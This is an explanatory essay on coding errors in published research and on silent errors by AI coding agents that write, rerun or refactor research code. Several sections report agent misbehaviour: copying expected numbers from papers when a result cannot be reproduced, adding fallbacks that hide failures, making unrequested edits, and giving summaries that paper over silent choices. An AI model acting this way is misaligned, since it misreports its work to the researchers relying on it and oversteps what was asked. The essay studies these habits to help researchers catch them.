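Another sociologist, Christin Munsch, made similar mistakes in a 2015 paper suggesting that people, especially men, are more likely to cheat on a spouse who earns more than they do. She published a six-page correction of "several errors related to the coding of missing data", according to Retraction Watch's *Are non-breadwinners more likely to cheat?* (2018). The errors had made most of her conclusions look stronger than they were, but the journal did not retract the paper.

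### Country codes treated as a quantity

Also in 2015, Jean Decety and colleagues published a study of children in six countries. When given the chance to share stickers, children from Christian and Muslim households shared fewer on average than children from non-religious ones. The claim made headlines, according to Boise State Public Radio (2016).

In *What is the association between religious affiliation and children's altruism?*, Shariff, Willard and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the data Decety had shared with them. They were interested partly because their own research often seemed to point the other way. The data file numbered the countries, with 1 for the US, 2 for Canada and so on. Decety's team had intended to give each country its own constant, but their regression treated the country number as a quantity, the same mistake as in the earlier example of US state codes.

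The differences in sharing between countries did not follow the numbering. Other things equal, children in South Africa shared about 1.5 fewer stickers than children in the US, and children in Turkey about 0.7 fewer. The proportion of religious households also varied by country, so some of these gaps appeared as an effect of religion in a regression that did not fully account for country.

When Shariff and colleagues left country out entirely, children from religious households shared 0.50 fewer stickers. When they gave each country its own constant, the difference fell to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.21. Other associations that Decety's team had reported also disappeared: that children from religious households recommended harsher punishments, and that more religious parents described their children as more empathetic and more sensitive to injustice.

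One result remained in a weaker form. Children from more religious households shared slightly less when religiosity was measured by degree rather than by affiliation. An increase of one standard deviation in religiosity went with about 0.2 fewer stickers shared, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.07 depending on the measure and the model. Decety and his coauthors eventually retracted the article. In their notice, which UChicago News reprinted, they wrote that country was the main predictor of several outcomes, but that the link between religiousness and sharing remained significant.

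### Treatment groups reversed

A trial at a single site in Baltimore tested a three-month program in which nurses helped patients manage chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. Half of the 240 patients received the program and half usual care. The results, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2018, seemed to show that the program reduced COPD-related hospital admissions and emergency visits and improved patients' quality of life, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors.

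The researchers then discovered that a programming error had reversed the two groups. *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program* (Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues, 2019) reports the corrected results. Over six months, patients in the program averaged 1.40 COPD-related admissions and emergency visits, compared with 0.72 for patients in usual care (difference 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.15). The program had appeared to reduce hospital visits but was now associated with more of them. The difference in quality of life was not statistically significant.

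A single wrong recode can cause an error like this. If a file numbers the groups 1 and 2 and a script converts them to 0 and 1 the wrong way round, every patient changes group. Each group still has 120 patients, no value is missing or out of range, and the raw difference in visits changes sign but keeps its size and p-value. A researcher could catch the error by checking a few patients against the original list of group assignments. The false result may have attracted less suspicion because the program was designed to help patients, whereas the authors described the true result as unanticipated.

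Swapping only some participants between trial groups can be hard to detect. In 2024, a *JAMA* journal retracted a trial that had found vaping more effective than nicotine gum for quitting smoking. In Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024), one of the trial's authors explains that the data placed 109 people from the nicotine replacement group in the vaping group and 109 the other way, so the group sizes were still correct. The authors noticed the error only when they began a second analysis of the data, and correcting it changed the main results. Random swaps shrink the difference between groups, or reverse it if more than half of each group is swapped.

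### Debt and growth

The best-known case combines a plain error with choices that researchers still dispute. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by government debt as a share of GDP. They reported average economic growth of about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90%, and -0.1% when it was higher. The paper became an important argument for cutting public spending. Congressman Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited it as the only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

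Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried repeatedly to reproduce the result and failed. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online, but not a record of which series, years and methods they had used. His professors at first assumed the mistake was his. It took him about a month to convince one of them otherwise, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin used it to separate three causes of the low figure in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

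The first was an error in a spreadsheet formula, which averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49 and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission changed the average for high-debt countries, because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in these years, and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada were already missing for another reason. Belgium had 25 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.6%.

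The second cause was that Reinhart and Rogoff excluded some early postwar years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt. New Zealand's economy grew by about 8%, 12% and 11% in three of its four excluded years and shrank by about 10% in the other. Without those years, its only high-debt year was 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff kept the same period for the US, whose economy shrank in three of the four years. Herndon and colleagues objected that the paper did not mention or explain the exclusions.

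The third was the weighting, which is an analytic choice. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged growth within each country and then averaged the countries, so New Zealand's single year counted as much as the UK's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%. Herndon and colleagues gave every year in every country the same weight, but acknowledged that growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 years from one country may not contain 19 times as much information as one year.

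Their calculations show how the three causes combined:

| How the high-debt average was calculated | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All available years, each with equal weight | 2.2% |
| With the spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With those two and the spreadsheet error | 0.0% |
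| With all three and a small copying error | -0.1% |

Fixing only the spreadsheet and copying errors would have raised Reinhart and Rogoff's average from -0.1% to 0.3%, still far below the 3.0% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP. Most of the gap came from the excluded years and the weighting together. The exclusions changed New Zealand's average from 2.6% to -7.6%, and the weighting gave that figure a seventh of the weight in the overall average. The table therefore does not support the World Economic Forum guide's attribution of the -0.1% to "a basic Excel error", which is how many people remember the case.

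Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error but replied that they had always put more weight on medians. In their published paper, median growth was 2.9% in countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 1.6% in those above 90%. When they restored the missing data and recalculated the medians with their own weighting, the figure for countries above 90% rose to 2.5%. Even by their preferred method, the drop in growth at 90% shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4.

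### An inherited program

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory, which studied the structure of proteins in cell membranes, lost several years of work because of an error in an in-house program inherited from another laboratory. Researchers in this field direct X-rays at a protein crystal and record pairs of spots. Small differences in brightness within each pair help them tell a structure from its mirror image. When the program converted the measurements into a different form, it swapped the two members of each pair, so every difference had the wrong sign.

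Chang found the fault in 2006, after he read a paper in *Nature* that conflicted with his structures. He and his coauthors retracted three papers in *Science* and reported that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures, according to Science's *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006). They published corrected structures the next year.

The methods section of the first paper, from 2001, named only two standard software packages, so readers could not have known that another program had altered the data. The later papers' results could not expose the error either, because the group had used the same program to produce them. Social scientists run a similar risk when they reuse a cleaning script from an earlier project, since two papers may agree because they share a faulty recode.

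### How often audits find errors

These cases show how much damage an error can do, but not how many papers contain one. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports the largest recent audit in those fields. Teams of researchers reran and examined 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

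The teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time. They fixed problems such as wrong file paths and missing software packages themselves, and did not count them as failures. But they found coding errors in about 25% of the articles (26 of 110, according to Singh and colleagues). Errors appeared in 26% of the economics articles and 16% of the political science articles.

The audit defined coding errors broadly to include mistakes in the dependent variable, the main explanatory variable, the controls, the sample and the model, as well as differences between the code and the article's description of it. For example, an article has an error if it names one estimator and the code uses another, even if the code's estimator is a good one. Some errors did not affect the conclusions. The serious ones included large numbers of duplicated observations and treatment variables that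 were mislabeled for many or all people.

Most teams chose an article from a short list in their own field, often because they knew the methods or liked the journal, so the articles were not a random sample. Only 3.6% of teams gave doubts about the main results as a reason, so distrust of the articles probably did not raise the error rate much. Other features of the audit probably made the rate too low. Only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and cleaning code, so in most cases the teams could not see how the authors had recoded variables, merged files or built the sample. Fewer results also held up when more experienced teams varied the analysis, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some problems.

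What counted as an error in the audit was also partly a matter of judgment. Brodeur's team sent each report to the original authors before making it public, and about 95% of those contacted responded. The authors and the team still disagreed on some point in 23% of the articles, though not necessarily about a coding error.

Two other checks took place before publication. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five replication packages in the World Bank's reproducibility checks could be reproduced as submitted. They also cite figures from the American Economic Association, whose journals check packages after conditionally accepting a paper. Of 404 manuscripts at that stage, the checkers recommended 31, or about 8%, for acceptance without changes to the package.

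| Check | Papers covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 articles in leading journals | Errors in the code, and differences between the code and the article | Found in about 25% |
| World Bank | Packages submitted for checking | Packages that reproduced the results as submitted | About 20% |
| American Economic Association | 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts | Packages that needed no changes | 31 (8%) |

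The last two rows do not mean that 80% or 92% of the papers had false results. A package can need changes because a file or an instruction is missing, which is easier to notice than a wrong number. Not all of the discrepancies that Schwartz and colleagues' AI workflow flagged in its check of 4,452 packages are errors, either. The low pass rates before publication are compatible with the 85% that Brodeur's teams found afterward, because most of the journals in their audit have a data editor who checks packages, so many authors had probably already fixed theirs.

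Brodeur's teams also rewrote 23 analyses in different statistical software. They found major differences from the original results in three cases and minor ones in ten. Another team used a different version of the same software, and the size and significance of the estimates changed noticeably. The teams chose which analyses to rewrite, so these counts do not measure how often rewriting changes a result in general.

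As with Reinhart and Rogoff, analytic choices mattered as well as errors. When the teams tried reasonable alternatives to the original choices, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant remained so, with the same sign. The figure was 64% when they changed the sample and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome, although the 45% comes from only 96 estimates. An agent that replaces one defensible recode with another could therefore make a significant result nonsignificant without making an error.

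### Reproducible and wrong

About 15% of the results in the Brodeur audit did not reproduce fully, which corresponds to about 16 of the 110 articles. Even if all of those articles had coding errors, at least nine or ten of the 26 articles with errors must have reproduced fully. The true number is probably higher, because faulty code usually gives the same wrong result on every run.

A replication package that begins with cleaned data can hide an error. If Karraker and Latham had published only their regression code and a file with a finished "divorced" variable, anyone could have reproduced their tables. The file would have recorded the dropouts as divorced, but the published code would have contained no error. The COPD trial's error would have been hidden in the same way if its data file had listed each patient under the wrong group. Recoding, merging and harmonization usually take place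 before the cleaned file exists, so a partial package leaves them out.

### Which errors come to light

All of these cases became public because somebody could check the work. Karraker had a complete script and sent it when asked. Reinhart and Rogoff shared their spreadsheet, and Decety shared his data. The researchers who ran the COPD and vaping trials found their own mistakes. Chang's error lasted longest, and outsiders had no way to inspect the program behind it. If an author has lost the script, or edited the data by hand without keeping a record, a reader who doubts a number may never find out why it is wrong.

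People also need a reason to look for errors. Lin and Brown had a conflicting estimate, Herndon could not reproduce a famous result, and Shariff's team had conflicting research of its own. People are less likely to check a little-read paper or an expected result. Authors who discover a mistake before publication can fix it or abandon the paper, which leaves no public record.

The known cases are therefore a poor guide to the typical error. They are probably more damaging than most, because a mistake that changes nothing rarely leads to a retraction, and they are only a small share of the total. Gilbert Gee, the editor who handled the Karraker and Latham retraction, wrote that he would not be surprised if coding errors were "fairly common" and most never came to light. This was an impression rather than a count, but the Brodeur audit later supported the idea that such errors are fairly common,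 at least in economics and political science.

### Human work as the baseline

A single mistake by a coding agent does not show that it is less reliable than the researcher or research assistant who would usually write the script instead. Roughly a quarter of the articles in a selective set of leading journals contained a coding error.

However, a fair comparison has to use the same unit. The 25% figure is for whole articles, while tests of agents often count single tasks or variables. If an analysis has 100 steps and a researcher has an independent 0.3% chance of making a mistake at each one, about 26% of such analyses will contain at least one mistake. Under the same assumptions, an agent that gets 97% of steps right would make at least one mistake in about 95% of analyses.

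Published code has also usually been checked more than agents' code. The articles in the audit had passed through coauthors, reviewers and often a data editor, so researchers' first drafts probably contain more errors than the published code. Tests of agents often score the first version that the agent submits as finished. A fairer comparison would use first drafts from both, or give an agent's code the same review as a colleague's before counting the errors.

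The right baseline also depends on the task. When an agent writes a new analysis, the natural comparison is with a person writing the same analysis. But if the agent is refactoring a working script, the researcher could instead leave the script alone, which would add no new errors. None of these audits measured how often people break a working script when they reorganize it.

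## How often agents' code runs and gives a wrong result

No published study appears to have measured how often current coding agents break a working research pipeline when they refactor it. A direct test would give agents many finished pipelines to reorganize, then compare every number before and after. Researchers have instead tested agents on writing new analyses, running other people's code, and editing short programs or general software. The Next Steps benchmark used real survey data, but its agents built variables from instructions and had no existing script to preserve. Errors in papers that AI systems write from start to finish are even less comparable, because those systems also choose the question and the method.

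Results from these other tasks could overstate or understate the risk in refactoring. An agent with a working script can see how the researcher handled each variable and can run it to get the numbers the new version should return. But a whole pipeline is longer than most test tasks, and many of its choices have no written explanation.

### Writing a new analysis

Galiani and colleagues compared a chatbot, which wrote a script without running it, with an agent that could also run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. Across their 40 tasks and six models, the chatbot succeeded 84% of the time and the agent 97%. An earlier version of the paper, which gives results for only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports 79% for the chatbot and 97% for the agent.

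The agent removed almost all loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. If all of the agent's 3 failures per 100 attempts were silent, the chatbot must have had about 6 silent failures and 10 loud ones per 100. The silent share of all failures would then have risen from about 38% with the chatbot to 100% with the agent. The agent's true share is a little lower than 100% because a few loud failures remained.

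This pattern is expected, because a wrong coefficient produces no error message for the agent to work from. Most of the improvement came from letting the chatbot revise its script. Adding a related code example to the prompt, the closest thing in this study to an old script, helped the chatbot more than the agent.

Price is not much of an obstacle to using an agent. The agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much as the chatbot's, but each additional correct answer cost only $0.02 to $1.13, depending on the model. An hour of a researcher's time spent looking for a silent error costs far more.

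Silent errors were much more common on harder tasks with a weaker model. Yan and colleagues examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. Of 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (70%) returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. DS-STAR delivered a result in 970 of the 1,054 runs, and about 42% of those results were silently wrong.

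That rate is probably a poor guide to how the best agents perform. The audited runs used the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and many tasks required finding the relevant data among many mismatched files. On the benchmark where the team had scores from human experts, the experts averaged 0.77 out of 1 and DS-STAR averaged 0.48. The split between loud and silent failures is more likely to apply elsewhere. The team's own system, which used the same model, cut the number of runs that delivered nothing by 71% but silent errors by only 29%.

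Many of these errors began with a misunderstanding of the data. When the team removed the step in which its system inspects the source files before analyzing them, silent errors rose from 289 to 409. An agent that refactors a pipeline starts with some knowledge of the data, because the old script may show that 999,996 means "no answer", but it loses that advantage if it deletes the line that shows this.

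### Running code that already works

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* comes closer to refactoring, because its agents worked with published scripts. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent must report a coefficient or a value shown in a plot. For 211 tasks, the published code gave identical results in three manual runs. The other 10 come from studies with missing data or code, so the correct response is that the result can't be reproduced.

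The team removed names and titles from the replication packages but otherwise left the files as their authors had published them. Many scripts relied on missing software packages or on file paths that worked on only one computer, so the agents had to edit the code before it would run. Subtracting the correct answers and the failures from 100% gives the share of tasks with a silently wrong answer:

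| Agent and materials | Correct | No answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, code and data | 93.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, with the paper as well | 94.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Codex, code and data | 62.1% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Codex, with the paper as well | 65.4% | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex, with the paper and a prompt to match it | 74.1% | 0.5% | 25.4% |

Some of Claude Code's wrong answers may have come from misreading a plot or picking the wrong number from a table, which would not damage a pipeline. Errors were spread across papers, so Claude Code got every task right for only 78% of papers, close to the 76% expected if each paper had four tasks and the errors were independent.

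Codex more often failed to answer and more often gave a wrong answer, and helping it finish did not remove its silent errors. The last row of the table comes from a prompt that told the agent to try alternative defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the published ones. Failures to answer fell by 17 percentage points, almost to zero, while correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 5. The gain in correct answers is hard to interpret, because an agent that copied the published number from the paper would also have scored as correct.

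The 10 tasks with results that were impossible to reproduce suggest that agents copy numbers from the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports that both agents, when given only the code and data, recognized every time that they could not reproduce the result. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text. With the prompt to match the paper, Codex's accuracy fell further, to 60%, and Claude Code's was 70%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only 10 tasks. But a researcher who gives an agent both an old script and the published tables should check that the code produced every number in the new tables.

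Agents may also return a number because no one has told them they can decline to answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that requested data from online services, which sometimes returned well-formed but wrong values. Even when the suspect value came with a warning, the agents gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut this to 18.2%. A similar line in a refactoring request, such as "stop and report any step you cannot reproduce", is easy to add, but no one has shown that it works as well for scripts.

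Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Code also did not make fewer silent errors than Codex on every test. The SocSci-Repro-Bench team tried both agents on 54 social science tasks from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors. With this information removed, Claude Code gave wrong answers to about 10% of tasks and Codex to about 7%, although Codex also left 17% unanswered. The perfect scores therefore probably included some answers that the agents had looked up or inferred.

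Silent errors may be rarer when the task is narrow. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that reran up to three regressions of one type from each of 92 studies. It succeeded from start to finish in 87% of the studies, and the failures came from incomplete replication materials. The workflow applied the same template to every study, whereas an agent that refactors a pipeline has to work with whatever code the original author wrote.

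### Rewriting short programs

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) directly tested whether rewritten code still did the same thing. They gave six models 364 short Python programs and asked for two rewrites of each, one simpler and one faster. The prompt told the model to return the program unchanged if it could not rewrite it safely.

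Differential fuzzing runs the old and new programs on many automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. If a rewrite changes "65 or older" to "over 65", a test that uses only ages 30 and 70 will pass, but a fuzzer that uses many ages will probably include 65 and find the difference. Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 or 2,000 inputs per program and counted a rewrite as not equivalent if any output differed.

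| Source of the programs | Existing tests per program | Rewrites analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |

The share of rewrites that were not equivalent to the original ranged from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. The rate was highest for APPS, which has the most complex programs. Existing tests missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites in each of the three sets. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share, perhaps because they tend to follow the same paths through the code.

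These percentages have different denominators. The models produced 4,368 rewrites, but Dristi and Dwyer left out 830 that ran too long or did not compile. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against reading the results as rates for every attempt. The 202 faulty rewrites that passed the tests are 22% of the faulty rewrites, 6% of those analyzed and 5% of all generated. For a researcher whose scripts have no tests, the more relevant figure is the 26% of analyzed rewrites that ran but were not equivalent.

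For current agents, 26% is almost certainly too high. Five of the six models date from 2023 or 2024, and none could run its code, an ability that made a large difference in the study by Galiani and colleagues. A research pipeline also usually runs on one dataset, so a difference in output that appears only on inputs outside that dataset cannot change the finding. However, the programs were far shorter than a pipeline, and the models did worse on longer programs.

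### Rewriting published economics calculations

The results from Schwartz and colleagues' AI workflow are more favorable to newer models. After trying to reproduce each article's results, the workflow looked for faster or more accurate ways to calculate them. In 1,535 articles it found a reimplementation, which uses better programming practice, such as processing a whole column at once. In 1,324 it found a reformulation, which uses different mathematics or a better algorithm. Counting both kinds, it made a calculation more than 10 times faster in 496 articles.

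The workflow reproduced the original results to check whether it had interpreted the code and methods correctly. The 496 articles include only speed-ups with "similar or greater accuracy". This standard is sensible for improving a calculation but looser than the one for refactoring. A reformulation may replace an approximation with an exact result, so its output can be more accurate than the original but different from it.

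The 496 articles show that AI can speed up real research code without losing accuracy, but they do not give an error rate because the count leaves out unsuccessful rewrites. The workflow also selected which calculations to improve, and slow numerical routines are easier to check than a recode whose purpose is unclear. Schwartz worked on this project as a contractor for Anthropic.

The workflow flagged discrepancies in the articles or appendices of 3,460 of the 4,452 packages (78%). These discrepancies came from the earlier attempt to reproduce the published results, so they don't measure mistakes in rewriting, and some may be the workflow's own mistakes. One mismatch anywhere may be enough for a flag. If each article and its appendix contained 300 numbers, and each number had an independent 0.5% chance of a mismatch, the same 78% of articles would have at least one.

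In the same project, removing a single unit from the data, such as one person or country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. This is a worst case, because most units have much less influence and an estimate near zero can easily double. Still, a refactored script that silently drops one row can change a published number a great deal.

### Fallback code that hides an error

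An agent can turn a visible error into a silent change by writing a fallback, a second method that runs if the first one fails. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke asked Codex for a program that groups wiki pages by topic using a standard clustering method. Goedecke writes that agents given this kind of task usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first one fails. The user sees groups either way and may not know which method produced them.

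In the commuting study, a refactored Python script might load regional unemployment like this:

```
try:
    rates = pd.read_csv("data/unemployment.csv")
except Exception:
    rates = pd.DataFrame({"region": survey["region"].unique(),
                          "rate": 5.0})
```

If the file is missing, the script gives every region an unemployment rate of 5% and continues. Suppose each percentage point of unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.10 points, and unemployment averages 0.3 percentage points lower for each ten extra minutes of commuting. With the real rates, the estimated effect of ten extra minutes is a 0.05-point drop in satisfaction. The estimate shrinks to 0.02 points when every region has the same 5% rate, because the regression no longer adjusts for unemployment.

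The fallback doesn't affect the results while the file is in place, so the researcher's first comparison of old and new results will find no difference. The results change only when somebody moves the file or runs the script on another computer. Without the fallback, the script would have stopped with an error that took a minute to fix.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, measured how common such patterns are by using a program to scan code for 15 warning signs, including hidden errors and success messages after a failed step. The program found 0.435 serious warnings per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 in 955 files written by people. The files attributed to AI had the higher rate in Python, in JavaScript and in TypeScript. The program flags patterns rather than confirmed errors, and Parris designed it to look for this kind of failure. A regression should not use a made-up unemployment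 rate, but some fallbacks are good design in ordinary software, such as a weather app showing yesterday's forecast when it cannot get today's.

Goedecke and Parris both suspect training is the cause. Code that finishes is more likely to pass a simple test or please a human rater than code that stops, so training may reward a model for keeping a script running. Neither has tested this explanation, but it fits the fact that developers have to discourage this habit explicitly. The recommended instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* prohibit "success-shaped fallbacks" and require the agent to report errors instead of hiding them. They also require it to make reasonable assumptions and to stop for questions only when it is truly blocked.

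A researcher can copy the first of these instructions into a refactoring request and search the new script for "try" and "except" in Python, "tryCatch" in R or "capture" in Stata. Asking a language model to find fallbacks may work less well. In Parris's tests, the scanner flagged 44 problems for every one that a model flagged, although some of the scanner's extra warnings may have been false alarms.

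### Unrequested edits

An agent can also change the analysis while doing something else. When asked to fix a file path, it might also add a rule that drops people with implausible ages. The rule may be defensible, but the researcher did not ask for it and may not look for it in a long list of edits.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) provides the best current evidence. The study covered 7,660 successful sets of edits by 18 recent models in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. The researchers split each set into blocks of neighboring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the project's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

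On a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's edits were unneeded, compared with 14% for human developers. On longer tasks in several languages, the averages were 20% for agents and 22% for developers. Agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers on the Python tasks, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation.

The comparison depends on how well the tests cover what the code is meant to do. Goel and colleagues added a stricter check, which also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program in the same way as it would change the developer's version. With this check, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers, instead of 2.3 points better. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

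More troubling for researchers, 89% of the unneeded blocks the team probed on the Python benchmark changed how the program behaved. For instance, the new code might raise an error for an input that the old code accepted, or hide an error that the old code reported. All of these edits had passed the project's tests. The equivalent in a research script would be an extra filter or a new treatment of missing values that leaves every checked number the same.

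Better models did not clearly leave less unneeded code. On the Python tasks, a model's success rate had almost no correlation with the share of its code that was needed (-0.10). On the longer tasks, that share tended to be lower for models that solved more problems (-0.59). Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the requested fix, so it was rarely left over from debugging. An agent asked to audit its own edits found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks it flagged were needed.

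The study had current models edit existing code, as a refactoring request would. But most of its tasks asked the agent to fix or add something, so the tests were supposed to give a different result afterwards, whereas refactoring should leave the results unchanged. No one has counted unneeded edits in research scripts.

Agents also reorganize code without being asked. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found unrequested refactoring in 21% of agents' edits to Java projects, compared with 37% of developers' edits. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extreme cases can be hard to review. In one public project, someone asked an agent to remove three lines of unused code, and it changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

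In the Java study, edits with unrequested refactoring were less likely to compile, but not significantly more or less likely to resolve the issue. The Java compiler catches many kinds of mistakes before a program runs. R, Stata and Python check much less in advance, so a similar mistake in a research script might stop the script only when the faulty line runs, or not at all.

Each additional request to tidy the same code gives an agent another chance to change it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents that received repeated requests mostly made ordinary code edits rather than recognized kinds of refactoring. On a set of homework programs, GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions more than 200 times as often as it merged functions back together. The agents also sometimes undid their own earlier edits. It is therefore better not to ask for more improvements once a reorganized script is satisfactory.

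### Errors that agents carry forward

A silent change does more damage if later work builds on it. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents that added features to a program in stages, with hidden tests after each stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

The agents wrote their own tests, but passing them was weak evidence of success. Among stages where an agent's tests covered all the stated requirements, 45% still failed the hidden tests. Most of those failures followed an earlier error that the agent had missed. Agents barely changed how they worked after a failed stage, presumably because they didn't know it had failed. A researcher creates a similar situation by asking an agent to reorganize the recodes one day and the regressions the next.

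Running the same agent again may not expose the error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that wrong fixes from five attempts at the same software task were nearly identical, because the agent misread the request the same way each time. Five matching results from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than five from people who worked separately. Different models shared only some of these misreadings. Seven tasks misled at least three of the four models tested, while 16 misled only one.

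## Choices that agents settle when nobody has specified them

Instructions for an analysis almost always leave out rules that the code needs. A researcher who tells an agent to "control for education" in the commuting study hasn't said how to handle a survey that records nine kinds of qualification. The agent could enter all nine as categories, group them into three levels or convert them to years of schooling. It could treat a foreign diploma as its nearest local equivalent or as missing. Each option is defensible, and the agent picks one because the script can't run without a choice. It then reports in its summary that the model controls for education, which would be true whichever option it picked.

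If a methods section leaves four rules open and each has two reasonable readings, it describes 16 different analyses. With ten such rules, it describes 1,024. Many of these will give nearly the same answer, but a reader who sees only one result cannot tell how it compares with the others.

An agent that refactors a complete script can follow the decisions in the old code. The old code leaves some choices unspecified when part of it is missing, when someone edited the data by hand, or when the request adds something new, such as another survey wave.

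### What one published paper left out

In 2014, the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan published a study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. They found no general effect. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 of the study's coefficients, with varying amounts of information about the original analysis. A match counted as exact if the effect size, its test statistic and its significance stars all agreed with the published table.

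With the original Stata code, both agents matched the published results. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly, whatever other materials it had. Codex matched about 1% when given the methods and 39% when also given the published results. Both agents got the sign and significance level right much more often. With the least information, Claude Code got both right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. With the regression specification, both exceeded 91%.

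The errors that remained came mainly from gaps in the documentation. Neither the article nor its supplement explained four choices:

- how to treat the sentinel code 999,996 in the income variable
- what value of self-employment to give people outside the labor force
- how to group education codes that differed between the 1996 and 2006 surveys
- which country to use as the reference group

Different runs settled these points differently, and the number of respondents in the analysis of a single outcome varied by up to about 1,000.

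Some of the four choices leave more room for judgment than others. The only reasonable options for people with the sentinel code are to drop them or estimate their incomes. Self-employment leaves more room for judgment. Coding people outside the labor force as "not self-employed" keeps them in the regression, while leaving the value blank removes them all. The choice of reference country cannot remove anyone from the sample.

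This test probably understates how much the paper left out, because Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents several details missing from the paper and its supplement, including the names of the survey columns, the codes for labor-market status and a way to match country codes between the two surveys. Agents that had to work these out would have had more chances to diverge.

### Agents' habits and those of human teams

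In a larger experiment, the agents designed their own analyses. The benchmark was an earlier project in which 73 research teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and reached estimates from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent on the same question 20 times, from a written plan to a conclusion. They compared most of the results with a random 20 of the human teams:

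| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models estimated in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Average share with a significant negative effect | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Average share with a significant positive effect | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Average share with no significant effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |

Claude Code's models differed from one another about as much as the human teams' models did, while Codex's were more alike. No agent's model matched any human model on all 174 choices that the researchers recorded.

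On some points, however, the agents had strong habits that the human teams did not share. Every model from both agents controlled for a country's GDP per capita, compared with 8% of human models. Claude Code's main analysis put the number of immigrants in a country and the recent inflow of immigrants into the same regression, while none of the 342 human models used both as main variables. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. If two researchers use the same agent and say nothing about GDP, both will probably get it as a control, and their results could then agree partly because of that shared default.

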